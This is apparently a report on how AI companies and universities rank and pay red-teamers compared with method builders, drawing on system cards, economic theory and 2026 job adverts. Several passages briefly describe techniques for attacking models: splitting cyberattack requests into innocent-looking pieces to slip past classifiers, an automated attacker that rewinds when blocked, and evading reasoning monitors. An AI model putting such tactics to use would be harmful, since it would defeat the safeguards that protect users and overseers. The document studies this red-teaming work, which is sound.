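# How AI labs and universities hire and rank people who find flaws, compared with people who build methods

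## What breakers and method builders do, and how their status can be measured

Artificial intelligence companies, and the university departments that study their products, employ some researchers to build things and others to find out how those things fail. A *method builder* is a person whose main output is a model, training method, safeguard (such as a filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon) or other technique. A *breaker* is a person whose main output is demonstrated flaws in models, safeguards or methods. Breakers have many job titles, including red-teamer, evaluator and adversarial machine learning researcher.

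How highly an employer ranks breakers probably affects who goes into the work and how hard they push when they find a flaw. No dataset records that ranking, so anyone studying it has to choose signs of rank that are visible from outside. Looking at each group's role in a model release helps identify those signs.

### One model's path to release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a long document on how the company built and tested the model. Method builders worked on the model first, training it on a large body of data and then putting it through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Part of this was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns from people's preferences among its answers. Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of the crowd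 workers it reaches through data-work platforms, so the same pool of outside workers does some of both building and breaking.

An *evaluator* designs and runs tests of what a model can do or tends to do, often to inform a *release decision*, which is a company's decision to deploy, delay, restrict or withhold a model. At Anthropic, evaluators on the Bio, Cyber and newly formed Takeoff Intel teams tested several snapshots of the model during training. These included "helpful-only" versions without the safety training, because refusals could otherwise hide what the model knew. The company counted the best score from any snapshot. The three teams summarised their findings in a report, which a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, then criticised. Members of that team are also breakers, but they looked for flaws in the evaluators' reasoning.

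The report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The two decided how strong the safeguards had to be, and the company released the model on that basis. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the threshold below which Anthropic could easily rule out the next danger level for automated AI research. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. When test scores are not enough to answer a question, people have to use their judgement, and whose judgement counts is a matter of status.

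The safeguards have their own builders and attackers. A *red team* attacks or misuses a system to find its weaknesses before others do, and a *blue team* defends the system and repairs what the red team finds. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the blue team's work included classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model names the outside firms that attacked these classifiers. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to write working cyberattacks, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one was ordinary bug-fixing, which its rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the attack into innocent-looking pieces. Only four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with help from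 a weaker model. Anthropic concluded that weaker models would probably do about as well alone. That may well be right, but the attackers could only report their findings, while the company that built the safeguards judged how much those findings mattered.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out a similar order of work for the company's periodic risk reports. Internal experts draft a report, others look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination". Neither the evaluators nor the people who trained the model get a vote, so the evaluators' lack of one does not by itself show that breakers have less power than builders.

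### From war games to chatbots

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the United States military, which used it for members of its own forces who played the enemy in war games. The colour refers to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for people who break into an organisation's systems to simulate a theft or an attack on infrastructure. AI companies then broadened it to include getting a model to give hateful, false or dangerous answers. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) defines it to cover harmful capabilities and harmful outputs as well as threats to infrastructure, and notes that the practice is still changing.

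The military meaning of "red team" was wider in one respect. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams alongside mock adversaries. Such a team could challenge a weapon in development, a commander's war plan, or the assumptions behind a whole strategy. A red team at an AI company more often receives a model, or a set of safeguards, and tries to defeat it. Someone who may only test whether a filter holds has a smaller job, regardless of skill, than someone who may question whether the system should be built.

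### Four kinds of breaker

Staff red-teamers are permanent employees who attack their own company's models. Some belong to dedicated teams, such as those at Google and Microsoft. Others work in legal, compliance or trust-and-safety departments, and on smaller projects red-teaming may be only part of someone's job.

Evaluators are often employees too, but they measure more than they attack. A staff red-teamer tests whether a safeguard will fail, while an evaluator of dangerous capabilities may turn the safeguards off to find out what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them.

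Security-style researchers at universities, security firms and AI companies typically publish *attack papers*, whose main result is that something fails. A *defence paper*, by contrast, mainly presents a method meant to resist failure. Security-style researchers can choose their targets more freely than staff red-teamers, and they answer to reviewers and readers instead of working to a product schedule. One person can do both kinds of work. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded and leads Microsoft's AI Red Team, also co-wrote a book on attacks on machine learning.

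The remaining group is contractors and crowdworkers. It ranges from specialist firms such as Trajectory Labs to the several hundred untrained crowdworkers whom Anthropic asked, early in its model development, to make a chatbot behave badly. The group could also include volunteers, more than 2,000 of whom attacked leading models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023.

Averages across everyone who finds flaws would be meaningless. A professor with a famous attack paper and a crowdworker on a data-work platform both demonstrate flaws, but their positions have almost nothing else in common.

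Breaking and building also overlap. Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, advertises for people to build secure test environments, software that analyses the results, and agent systems that get the best possible performance out of a model, and tells applicants that about half of their time will go into engineering. He is recruiting, so he has reason to make the job sound inventive, but the finished tests support his description. One of Anthropic's internal tests for Fable 5.1 is an automated attacker. A language model without safeguards plays a human red-teamer and gets 400 calls to the model under attack. When a classifier blocks it, it can rewind the conversation and try another route, and a separate check confirms whether it achieved its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Someone had to design this test and repair it when new security measures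 broke two of the tasks.

Builders test their own work and use what breakers find. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of how the company prepared its model Astra for release, describes testers who rerun every known jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) against the new defences. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The people who found the jailbreaks deserve part of the credit for a gain like that, though the figure measures only how well the defence works.

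Under these definitions, a person's *main* output decides such cases. Someone who writes an elaborate automated attacker is a breaker, because the attacker produces demonstrated failures. Someone who spends a month attacking her own filter to strengthen it is a method builder. A few people will fit neither description well.

### Five measures of status

Status is partly esteem, which no one can measure from a document, but five things that tend to accompany it are easier to observe.

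*Terms of employment and pay* cover whether a person has a permanent post or a contract, and how the pay compares with a method builder's.

*Staff and computing resources* decide what a breaker can attempt. The Defense Science Board listed among the causes of failure a red team too weak to give its opponents an interesting challenge, perhaps because it had too little money. Anthropic has made one promise under this heading that outsiders could in principle check: if its models reach a high threshold for automated research, it plans to make internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders for flaws that they report.)

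*Public credit* means authorship, prizes and named thanks. People can take this credit to their next job only if it goes to them rather than to their firm.

A breaker's *say over release* can range from supplying evidence, to making a recommendation that managers have to answer, to holding a veto. A finding can also influence a release without giving the person who found it any authority over the decision. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest category of cyber risk because of its evaluations, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. The findings clearly had some influence, as did an earlier incident in which agents in a cyber evaluation broke into another company's systems. But OpenAI does not say whether any evaluator could have insisted on the delay if the executives had wanted to go ahead.

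*Promotion to research authority* measures whether a job leads to *research authority*, which is the power to choose research questions, direct people and computing resources, and affect whether a model is released. The two measures are separate because a breaker can have some say over one release today but no prospect of ever running a research programme.

The five measures of status can diverge. Suppose a company pays an experienced security engineer as much as the engineers who train its models, and asks her to attack each new model in the two weeks before launch. She files a report, and managers she has never met decide whether to launch. She ranks with the builders on pay but has almost no say over release. Gillespie and colleagues describe a milder version of this among real employees. They write that staff red-teamers usually have the security of full employment, but may not be in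 a position to refuse a red-teaming request, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. Outside experts can face the reverse, when companies offer them prestige, free access or job opportunities instead of money. The essay draws on the team's earlier research and published material rather than a new survey, so it shows that these combinations are plausible but not how common they are.

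### Two hypotheses

The optimistic hypothesis is that breakers gain research authority because their organisation comes to depend on them. Finding a flaw that a system's makers missed often requires understanding the system better than they do, and a working attack is hard to dispute. A company that has promised to test for catastrophic risks also needs people whose judgement of those tests it can trust.

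The rival hypothesis is that breaking remains a *service function*, in which breakers test what others have built, on the builders' schedule, and have little say in what gets built or released. Because breakers need something to test, the builders set the agenda, and the findings tend to arrive late, when a delay is expensive. Anthropic admits that it used Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own evaluation software because staff were short of time. That is how a team works when someone else has set the deadline, although builders face time pressure too.

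Military experience lends some support to both. The Defense Science Board found red teams that had lost their independence to the bureaucracy, and others so far from decisions that they became "just another sideline critic". It also found a team that had been looking since the early 1970s for ways an enemy might find and threaten the Navy's missile submarines. That team had stable funding, access to the details of the submarine programme, and a direct line to a senior official outside the programme who could order corrections. The board drew on the experience of red teams in government and business, but its advice was for the Pentagon, so its findings may not apply to AI companies. They do suggest that the reporting line may matter more than the team's talent.

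The two hypotheses lead to different expectations on each measure.

| Measure | If breaking leads to research authority | If breaking remains a service function |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and pay | Permanent research posts on the same grades as method builders | Contracts and support posts, or good pay outside the research grades |
| Staff and computing | Budgets for questions that breakers choose | Budgets that follow the release calendar |
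| Public credit | Named authorship that counts towards senior posts | Thanks in a system card, often to a firm |
| Say over release | Findings can hold up a release against the builders' wishes | Findings inform a decision that others make |
| Promotion | Research leaders whose record is mainly in finding flaws | Breakers who rise only within red teams, or who switch to building first |

Pay is the weakest of the five tests. Companies pay well for scarce skills whether or not they give the people who have them any authority, so high salaries for breakers would fit either hypothesis. Whether breakers are promoted and whether they have a say over releases are much better tests, provided that one compares them with method builders of similar seniority, most of whom never decide a release or run a laboratory.

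Promotion is also hard to interpret as a measure of status, because breakers may move on to other work. The Defense Science Board reported that red-team members often called the experience the best training they had ever had, and that most of them would not stay in red teams permanently. If a former breaker now directs a large research programme, her promotion could be evidence of the status of either breakers or builders, depending on whether she got the post for the flaws she had found or for something she built afterwards.

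## Theory: why finding flaws may be rewarded too little or too much

An employer who wanted to reward people exactly according to their worth would find it easier to assess those who build methods than those who find flaws. A new training method produces a model that managers can try and customers can buy. Finding a flaw at best prevents a harm, and nobody can inspect a harm that didn't happen.

Factories have the same difficulty with maintenance and quality control. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why companies rarely keep up programmes that improve how they work. Part of their answer is that the harm from neglect is delayed. If a supervisor skips maintenance to keep a production line running, output rises that day, but the machines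 take months to wear out. During this "grace period" the shortcut looks like good management. Once the breakdowns start, staff have even less time for maintenance, which leads to more breakdowns.

Companies may neglect prevention even when there is evidence that it works. Repenning and Sterman cite research in which companies that committed seriously to total quality management, a set of methods for removing the causes of defects, outperformed their competitors. Yet fewer than 10% of the thousand largest American companies had well-developed programmes. None of the case studies involved AI. There, the delay could be shorter, since users can find a jailbreak within hours of a launch, or much longer for rare and catastrophic misuse.

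A successful attack, by contrast, is easy to observe, because anyone with access to the model can rerun a jailbreak and see whether it works, whereas nobody can show that a defence will resist every attack. People who look for flaws are therefore easy to assess when they find one but hard to assess when they don't, so an employer could reward them too much for finding a flaw and too little for a search that finds nothing.

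### A worked example

Suppose that a new method has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a diligent tester catches 60% of such flaws. A flaw costs the company 50 units if it ships the method unchanged, and 5 if it fixes the flaw first. These figures are invented to illustrate the problem.

The tester finds a flaw in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of projects, and each find saves 50 − 5 = 45 units, so the test is worth 0.12 × 45 = 5.4 units before its own cost. She files a clean report on the other 88% of projects. These include the 8% of all projects where she missed a flaw, so a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 8/88, or about 9%.

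The value of a clean report depends on whether it changes a decision. If the method would earn the company 30 units, the company would ship it even without a test, because the expected damage is only 0.2 × 50 = 10. A clean report then changes nothing. If the method would earn only 8 units, a sensible company would shelve it untested, but a clean report lowers the expected damage to about 4.5 and makes the method worth shipping. The test is then worth 3.4 units. About nine-tenths of that comes from projects in which the tester found nothing, so a manager who counted only her findings would miss most of her contribution.

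The manager also has to work out whether a tester did the work at all. Over ten independent projects, a diligent tester finds nothing with probability 0.88^10, or about 28%. An idle tester who files ten clean reports without looking has the same record. If the manager initially believes that one tester in ten is idle, ten clean reports should raise the probability that this tester is idle to about 29%, which is too low to justify firing anyone but high enough to delay a promotion. A diligent tester's chance of finding nothing takes 24 projects to fall below 5%. About one in nine diligent testers will, by luck, find three or more flaws in ten projects, and may look much better than equally careful colleagues.

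Skipping the test is just as hard to judge. In 88% of projects the company gets the same result whether it tests or not, so it has a slightly better than even chance of skipping five tests in a row and losing nothing. A manager who learned only from experience could easily conclude that the tests were a waste of time.

Managers can partly solve this problem by planting flaws. If they hide five in a system, a tester who catches 60% of such flaws will miss all five only about 1% of the time, so an empty report would be strong evidence that the tester wasn't looking. However, managers can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about. The method therefore shows whether a tester is looking, but reveals much less about whether she would notice a new kind of flaw, which is probably the more valuable skill.

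### Pay when only part of the job is measurable

A tester's employer can count the flaws she reports, but not the care with which she searched. Jobs like this are the subject of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer sees only a noisy measure of each. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a commission on each measure. Because the worker dislikes risk, the employer has to pay her extra to accept an income that depends partly on luck. If the tasks do not compete for her effort, the best commission on each one is

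B / (1 + r × c × σ²)

where B is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is the worker's aversion to risk, c is how steeply her cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure. The noisier the measure, the smaller the commission should be. Counting serious flaws is very noisy. In the worked example, ten projects produce 1.2 findings on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.

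Commissions cause a second problem when tasks compete for the same hours, because a reward for one task draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics said would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They prove that if a job is worthless without a task that can't be measured, the best contract has no commission, even for a worker who does not mind risk. In their model, any commission on the measurable task would draw all the worker's effort to it.

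A fixed wage works in the model only because people will do some work without a bonus. That seems a fair assumption about people who find flaws, since many volunteers have attacked AI models at hacking conferences.

Paying a flat amount per finding can steer testers toward less valuable work. Suppose a tester has two weeks. She can search for the serious flaw in the worked example, with a 12% chance of success, or produce 20 minor variations on a known jailbreak, each of which saves the company 0.1 units. The variations would earn her 20 payments, while the serious search would earn her 0.12 on average. If she chose the variations, the company would get work worth 2 units instead of 5.4, and her record would still look impressive.

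Paying only for serious flaws would remove that temptation, but she would earn nothing from 88% of her attempts. If each two-week attempt cost her 2 units, the company would have to pay about 17 units per serious flaw for her to break even on average. Someone would also have to decide which flaws were serious, and, as with the outside attacks on Fable 5.1, that person may work for the company whose safeguards are under attack.

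Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also helps explain why a company might pay outsiders for each flaw they find but pay its own staff a salary for the same work. They point out that a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. Employees look after the firm's assets, and strong rewards for immediate output would encourage them to neglect those assets. In a red team, the assets might be testing software and detailed knowledge of the company's models.

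In the model, an employer who can divide tasks between two equally able workers does best by giving one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak ones. So paying builders bonuses for higher benchmark scores and breakers a flat salary would not show that a company thought less of breakers.

The salary could also be high. The model predicts the form of a breaker's pay but not its level, because the fixed part of the wage only determines how the employer and the worker share the gains. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should restrict personal business at work most severely where performance is hardest to measure. A manager who cannot tell whether a breaker is working well might also restrict the breaker's choice of research questions, even though that is not personal business.

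### Paying people to take sides

Separate jobs for builders and breakers may also help an organisation learn more. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two people arguing opposite sides might teach an organisation more than one impartial investigator. In its model, a decision maker chooses between two opposing policies and the status quo. Evidence for only one policy leads to that policy, and evidence for both or neither leaves the status quo in place. The decision maker can link pay to the final decision but cannot contract to pay for evidence, because evidence is harder to verify.

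Imagine a company with a model in limited testing. It can release the model fully, withdraw it, or continue the limited testing. It hires one investigator to look for reasons to release the model and reasons to withdraw it, and pays her a bonus if it does either. Each search takes effort and has a 60% chance of producing evidence. Suppose she has decided to search for reasons to release the model. If she also searches for reasons to withdraw it, there is a 24% chance that only the second search succeeds and wins her the bonus. But there is a 36% chance that both succeed, in which case the findings cancel out and she loses the bonus the first search would have won her. Because the second search is more likely to lose her the bonus than to win it, no bonus, however large, would make that search worth her while.

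If each search has only a 40% chance of success, one investigator will do both, but the bonus has to be 12.5 units. The company then pays her 6 units on average for work that costs her 2. Two advocates, each paid a bonus only when the decision goes her way, would do the same two searches for bonuses of about 4.2 units each. The company would pay them 2 units on average in total.

This is an argument for employing breakers who argue against a release and leave the case for it to others. It also depends on breakers having some influence. If evidence against a release could never change the decision, an advocate paid according to the decision would have no reason to look for any. On this theory, giving breakers' findings real weight helps give breakers a reason to search, whether or not they deserve that influence.

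The argument is weaker where a company can pay for evidence directly. A working jailbreak is easy to check, so companies can offer bug bounties, and they could pay one person for each piece of evidence, whichever side it supported. The model is better suited to questions that are harder to settle, such as whether an AI system could replace a junior researcher. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, also covers contracts that pay for information, and concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

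A partisan breaker, who gains when a release stops, may exaggerate a flaw or keep quiet about the tests that the AI model passed. The version of the theory in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) rules this out by assuming that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. A company would have to enforce a similar condition, perhaps by requiring breakers to publish every test internally, including the ones that found nothing.

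### How to divide the credit

Even an employer who could see everyone's work would have to decide how much credit each person deserves for the result. One argument for favouring builders is that their work can take much more effort. An attacker needs only one approach that works, while the builder of a safeguard has to anticipate all of them, so an attack that took an afternoon can defeat a safeguard that took a year to build. Another argument is that finding a flaw has value only if somebody has built something worth protecting.

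The first argument is weak. A quick attack may depend on years of experience, and an employer who paid for hours of effort would reward the slowest attackers most. The second is stronger, but how much it favours builders depends on the method. A standard way to divide credit is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined the project. In the worked example, a method that earns 30 units is worth 20 units untested, after subtracting the expected damage, and 25.4 units with a tester. Under this rule, the builder gets 22.7 units of credit and the tester gets 2.7. If the method earns only 8 units, it is worth nothing untested, because the company would not ship it, and 3.4 units with a tester, so each person gets 1.7.

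The builder deserves most of the credit if a method would be worth using even without a test, but the builder and the breaker deserve equal credit if nobody could safely use it until someone had tried to break it. People may therefore disagree about the status of breakers partly because they disagree about how dangerous the systems are. Someone who expects AI models to do serious damage should value testing more than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about how skilled breakers are.

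The calculation probably understates the value of a good attack because it covers only one project. Repenning and Sterman distinguish between an extra hour of work, which raises output once, and an hour spent improving the process, which makes every later hour more productive. An attack can improve the process if colleagues turn it into a test that they run on every new model. Suppose building such a test costs 20 units and saves 5.4 units per project. It would lose money on one project but pay for itself by the fourth.

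A published attack can also save other people work. If 30 research groups are each about to put 1 unit of work into building on a defence that does not work, an attack published beforehand saves up to 30 units. If it is published after the groups have put in a total of 20 units, it saves at most 10.

Builders also produce tools that other people reuse for years, so these benefits are not unique to breakers. Not every attack has them either. Tests go out of date as models change, and the tenth variation on a familiar jailbreak teaches very little. The argument supports generous credit for attacks that reveal a new kind of weakness, and much less for a long list of similar ones.

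### Independence and influence

A company that hires people to find flaws must also decide whether to put them on the same team as the builders. If they share a team, they hear about plans early, when the plans are still easy to change. But they also depend on the builders' goodwill, and their shared manager may prefer a smooth launch to a thorough attack, or even tell them to hold back against the defenders. People on a separate team can speak more freely, but they often learn about a decision after the builders have made it.

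In the worked example, suppose that a tester inside the building team catches only 40% of serious flaws, because she is reluctant to embarrass her colleagues, but catches them early, when a fix costs 5 units. Her work is worth 0.2 × 0.4 × (50 − 5) = 3.6 units. A separate team catches 60%, but so late that a fix costs 30 units, so its work is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × (50 − 30) = 2.4 units. The separate team is the better choice only if a late fix costs less than 20 units. Competition makes so low a cost less likely, because delaying a launch costs more when a rival is about to release something similar.

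Beniers and colleagues nevertheless give a reason to test late. They compare advocates who search at the same time with advocates who take turns. If both search at once over two periods and one finds evidence early, the other will give up unless she can earn a reward for bringing the decision back to the status quo. But an advocate who has done nothing can also collect that reward, so the employer overpays. When the advocates take turns, the employer can avoid overpaying by setting the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found, but the decision is slower or rests on less evidence. An employer might therefore have breakers start after the builders have finished because it is cheaper, so starting late does not by itself show that breakers have low status. However, the model does not allow for fixes becoming more expensive with time, which is the main objection to testing late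 in AI development.

A breaker with little formal power might gain influence through a good record. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a planner who takes advice from a biased advocate over a series of important decisions. The planner learns how accurate the advice was, which gives the advocate some reason not to distort it. Similarly, managers will stop listening to a breaker who raises too many false alarms. But accuracy is hard to establish in this work, because if a company delays a release and fixes a flaw, nobody finds out how much damage the flaw would have done.

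A separate team can still have access to the work it tests, as the Navy's submarine red team showed. An AI company could set up a similar team, but it would have to give the team access to unfinished models and protect its members from the managers whose launches they delayed.

### Predictions

The theory of jobs with several tasks predicts that companies will pay employees who look for flaws mainly through fixed salaries and will reserve payment per flaw for outsiders. It doesn't predict whether those salaries will be lower than builders' salaries. If companies do pay these employees per flaw, either they have found a good way to measure how carefully the employees search or they are encouraging many trivial reports.

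If observability matters as much as the worked example suggests, we would expect breakers with a few famous attacks to have higher standing than equally careful evaluators who mostly report no flaws, and evaluators to complain more about having to justify their work. We would also expect universities to give more credit for attacks than companies do, because a published attack is a finished product for an academic but usually a problem to fix for a company.

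The theory of advocates predicts that findings will sometimes stop or change a release the builders wanted. If that never happens, the breakers may mainly serve to reassure customers and regulators. A company that wanted evidence against its own releases would also have good reason to protect the people who found it and to show them its plans early.

Career histories can help show whether employers rank builders above breakers because builders' contributions are easier to see, or because employers simply prefer building. If visibility is the reason, breakers who discover new kinds of attack, or whose tests other teams adopt, should be put in charge of research about as often as builders of similar seniority. If even those breakers have to build a successful method first, employers probably rank building higher for some other reason.

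## Job advertisements and pay: what employers ask for and offer

AI companies rarely explain how they rank people who find flaws, but they tell applicants what a job pays, what track record they want and what the work involves. Job advertisements are therefore good evidence of the terms of employment but weaker evidence of authority over research, since recruiters have good reason to make a job sound influential.

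Advertised salaries can leave out part of the pay. OpenAI offers equity, meaning shares in the company, on top of its listed ranges, and Google notes that its US figures exclude bonuses, equity and benefits. At a company whose value is growing quickly, the equity could be worth more than the salary. Readers also can't tell from an advertisement whom the company hired or where in the salary range that person started. The fairest comparison is between a job finding flaws and a job building methods at the same company, at about the same level and advertised at about the same time.

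### What the jobs involve

One of the clearest examples of a senior job for people who find flaws is OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, posted in April 2026. The researcher will design attacks, build demonstrations of AI systems pursuing goals that harm people, and study why safety techniques fail. They will also publish papers and mentor colleagues. OpenAI asks for at least four years' experience in red-teaming, security research or a related field, and a research record that shows "creativity in uncovering and exploiting system weaknesses". This fits the optimistic hypothesis, because a record of finding flaws counts as a qualification for senior research and applicants do not need to have built a successful method first.

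OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* is the closest equivalent job for a builder. OpenAI again wants a senior researcher with at least four years' experience, but in methods such as adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so it learns to resist them. The advertisement describes more research authority for the builder, who will "set the research directions and strategies" for making models safer, whereas the breaker will do research within four areas OpenAI has already laid out.

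That difference may only be a matter of wording, because OpenAI promises more to other breakers. In its advertisement for a *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming*, the successful applicant will "own the research and technical direction" of software that searches for flaws. OpenAI has picked the initial targets, which include jailbreaks of its classifiers and ways for a model to evade monitors that read its written reasoning. The researcher has a good deal of freedom in how to attack, and sets later priorities together with the teams responsible for each type of risk. Builders on the same team, Preparedness, have a similar mandate. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role is for someone to set research directions, develop safeguards and design red-teaming systems to test them.

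OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* post, which involves testing models' ability to help with cyberattacks, is much closer to a service role. It belongs to Intelligence and Investigations, a team that detects and stops abuse. The specialist works out what a model could do for a real attacker and whether the safeguards work, then turns the findings into "clear risk assessments and actionable recommendations" for other teams. Judging whether a failed test points to a serious danger takes expertise, but OpenAI does not promise the specialist a research agenda or publications.

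A builder working on the same danger may also have little freedom. The person hired for OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* will design safeguards against cyber misuse "under the guidance of senior technical and risk leadership".

Anthropic has a similar split among the people it hires to find flaws. For the role of *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, it wants deep expertise in security and experience of research with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Senior recruits will "set research strategy, define what problems are worth solving" and be responsible for the technical roadmap. That is at least as much research authority as OpenAI offers in any of the method-building jobs above.

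In *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), Anthropic advertises for someone to attack its products, including through payment fraud and account manipulation. Applicants need a record of discovering new attacks and public work such as blog posts, entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, or bug bounty reports. The person hired will research new ways of testing, but Anthropic does not offer them a say in research strategy.

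The comparison includes three more posts for builders. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026) appeared five days before the misalignment post. Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026) covers the first stage of training, and its *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) covers work on the versions of Claude that customers use. The salaries for all three come from copies on job boards, which can be out of date.

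| Breaker's post, month in 2026 and base salary | Builder's post, month in 2026 and base salary | Record the breaker needs | Breaker's say over research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Misalignment Research (April): $295,000–445,000 | OpenAI, Agent Post-Training (April): $295,000–445,000 | Four years in red-teaming or a related field, with a strong research record | Research within four set areas |
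| OpenAI, Automated Red Teaming (May): $295,000–445,000 | OpenAI, Frontier Risk Mitigations (August): $295,000–445,000 | Practical work with language models and large-scale automation | Owns the direction of automated red-teaming |
| OpenAI, Red Team Specialist, Cyber (August): $198,000–320,000 | OpenAI, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks (September): $380,000–500,000 | Depth in cybersecurity or in model evaluation | None promised |
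| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team, Cyber (March): $320,000–850,000 | *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (April): $350,000–850,000 | Deep security expertise and research with AI agents | Senior recruits set strategy |
| Anthropic, Red Team Engineer, Safeguards (July): $320,000–405,000 | Anthropic, Production Model Post-Training (March): $350,000–500,000 | New attacks and a public body of work | None promised |

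### Research pay and specialist pay

OpenAI listed the same pay range for its two research jobs in finding flaws as for its jobs in post-training and safeguards research. It probably has a standard range for researchers at this level, whether they find flaws or build methods. The range is wide, so two people in it could still earn very different salaries.

By October 2026, OpenAI was offering $380,000 to $500,000 for *Robustness & Safety Training*, which was $85,000 more at the bottom of the range and $55,000 more at the top than for the misalignment post. The difference is more likely to reflect a pay rise between the two advertisements than a premium for building methods, because an earlier job-board copy of the *Robustness & Safety Training* advertisement gives $295,000 to $445,000, the same range as for flaw-finding jobs in the spring. In September, OpenAI also offered the higher range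 for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, a job that mixes training models with testing them.

We can't tell whether the rise reached researchers who mainly break things, because OpenAI had stopped advertising for them. In mid-September, OpenAI listed 818 vacancies. Sixteen had titles beginning with "Researcher", and none of those mentioned red-teaming, though the Red Team Specialist post was still open. OpenAI may have filled the two research posts, which would be good news for breakers. Or it may have been giving more of the breaking to builders, since the researchers who design its cyber safeguards also have to attack them. We can't tell which from the number of vacancies. Nor would more red-team vacancies have shown that the work had higher status, since a company might have many because it values the work or because people keep leaving.

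The pay gap between OpenAI's two cyber posts is much harder to dismiss. The builder's minimum salary is $60,000 higher than the specialist's maximum, although OpenAI calls a cybersecurity background only "nice to have" for the builder. The company wants the builder to know deep learning, the technique behind modern AI models, and to be familiar with how language models are trained and fine-tuned.

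Experience with a particular danger does not necessarily bring higher pay. OpenAI wanted at least eight years' technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks for its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* job, advertised online in June, and offered $158,400 to $320,000. The agent safety post paid at least $380,000 and required no experience of safety work.

These figures suggest that OpenAI pays more for skill in machine learning than for knowledge of how attackers think. The misalignment researcher spends her time on attacks but still gets a researcher's salary, because she can also work on large models. Competition for people with that ability could account for the whole gap, so the gap need not mean that OpenAI looks down on finding flaws. Still, an expert in biological weapons who joins OpenAI to find flaws is likely to start on a lower pay range than a colleague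 who trains models.

OpenAI advertises its highest maximum pay for people who build its main models. Its *Researcher, Training* ad lists $300,000 to $600,000 for work on model architecture and seeks people who have already contributed to major training runs. The maximum is $155,000 above the spring maximum for red-teaming researchers, while the minimum is almost the same. A job-board copy of the ad gives a narrower range of $360,000 to $440,000, so the gap depends on which copy one uses. OpenAI expects these researchers to run experiments on their own, but it doesn't offer them the ownership of a research direction that it offers in automated red-teaming.

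At Anthropic, the advertised pay ranges for the Frontier Red Team and pre-training jobs have the same maximum, but the red-team minimum is $30,000 lower. The ranges are close, but the red-team maximum is more than two and a half times the minimum, so the range must cover several levels of seniority. The two ranges would look the same even if most people hired to find flaws started near the bottom and most people hired to build methods started near the top.

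The Frontier Red Team jobs may also no longer be mainly about finding flaws. In 2025, Anthropic was recruiting people for the team to run evaluations that would help make sure the models it released were safe. By March 2026, the team's projects included software that finds *and* repairs vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* job, online in May with the same salary range, involves building autonomous systems that behave like adversaries and agents that can detect and stop them. A salary of $850,000 for this work might reward finding flaws, building defences, or being able to do both.

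Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) gives slightly better evidence that finding flaws can earn a researcher's salary there. It lists $350,000 to $500,000, the same as for post-training. Another copy of the advertisement lists training models to subvert safety measures and building tools to evaluate jailbreaks among the team's projects. But the team also develops safety techniques, so this job is mixed too.

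Anthropic pays its product red-teamers less than its researchers, but the gap is smaller than at OpenAI. The maximum salary for Anthropic's Red Team Engineer is $95,000 below the maximum for post-training. The minimum for that job, $320,000, is the most that OpenAI offered its Red Team Specialist a month later. The jobs are not identical, since Anthropic requires a public record of attacks and OpenAI is willing to hire someone whose main strength is evaluation. But both companies wanted people to attack their products and safeguards, so a low salary for hands-on red-teaming is to some extent a company's choice.

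### Google DeepMind

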